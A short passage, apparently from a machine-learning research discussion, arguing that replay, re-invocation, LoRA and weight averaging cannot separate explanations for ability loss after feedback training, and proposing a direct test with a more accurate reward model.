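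Replay and re-invocation cannot distinguish between the explanations, because both add training data and also keep the model from changing much on that data. Replay does this with old subjects, and re-invocation does it with general prompts and the original model's probabilities. LoRA cannot distinguish between them either, because it can reduce how far the model moves from the original, the reward it earns and the number of directions in which its weights change, all at the same time. Recovering an ability by averaging the new weights with the original ones does not show that the ability was only hidden, because the average includes the original weights.

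None of these remedies corrected the reward model, so the reward view remains largely untested. A direct test would repeat Lin's experiment with a more accurate reward model and compare the losses at equal distance from the starting model, with distance measured on both the old tasks and the feedback prompts.
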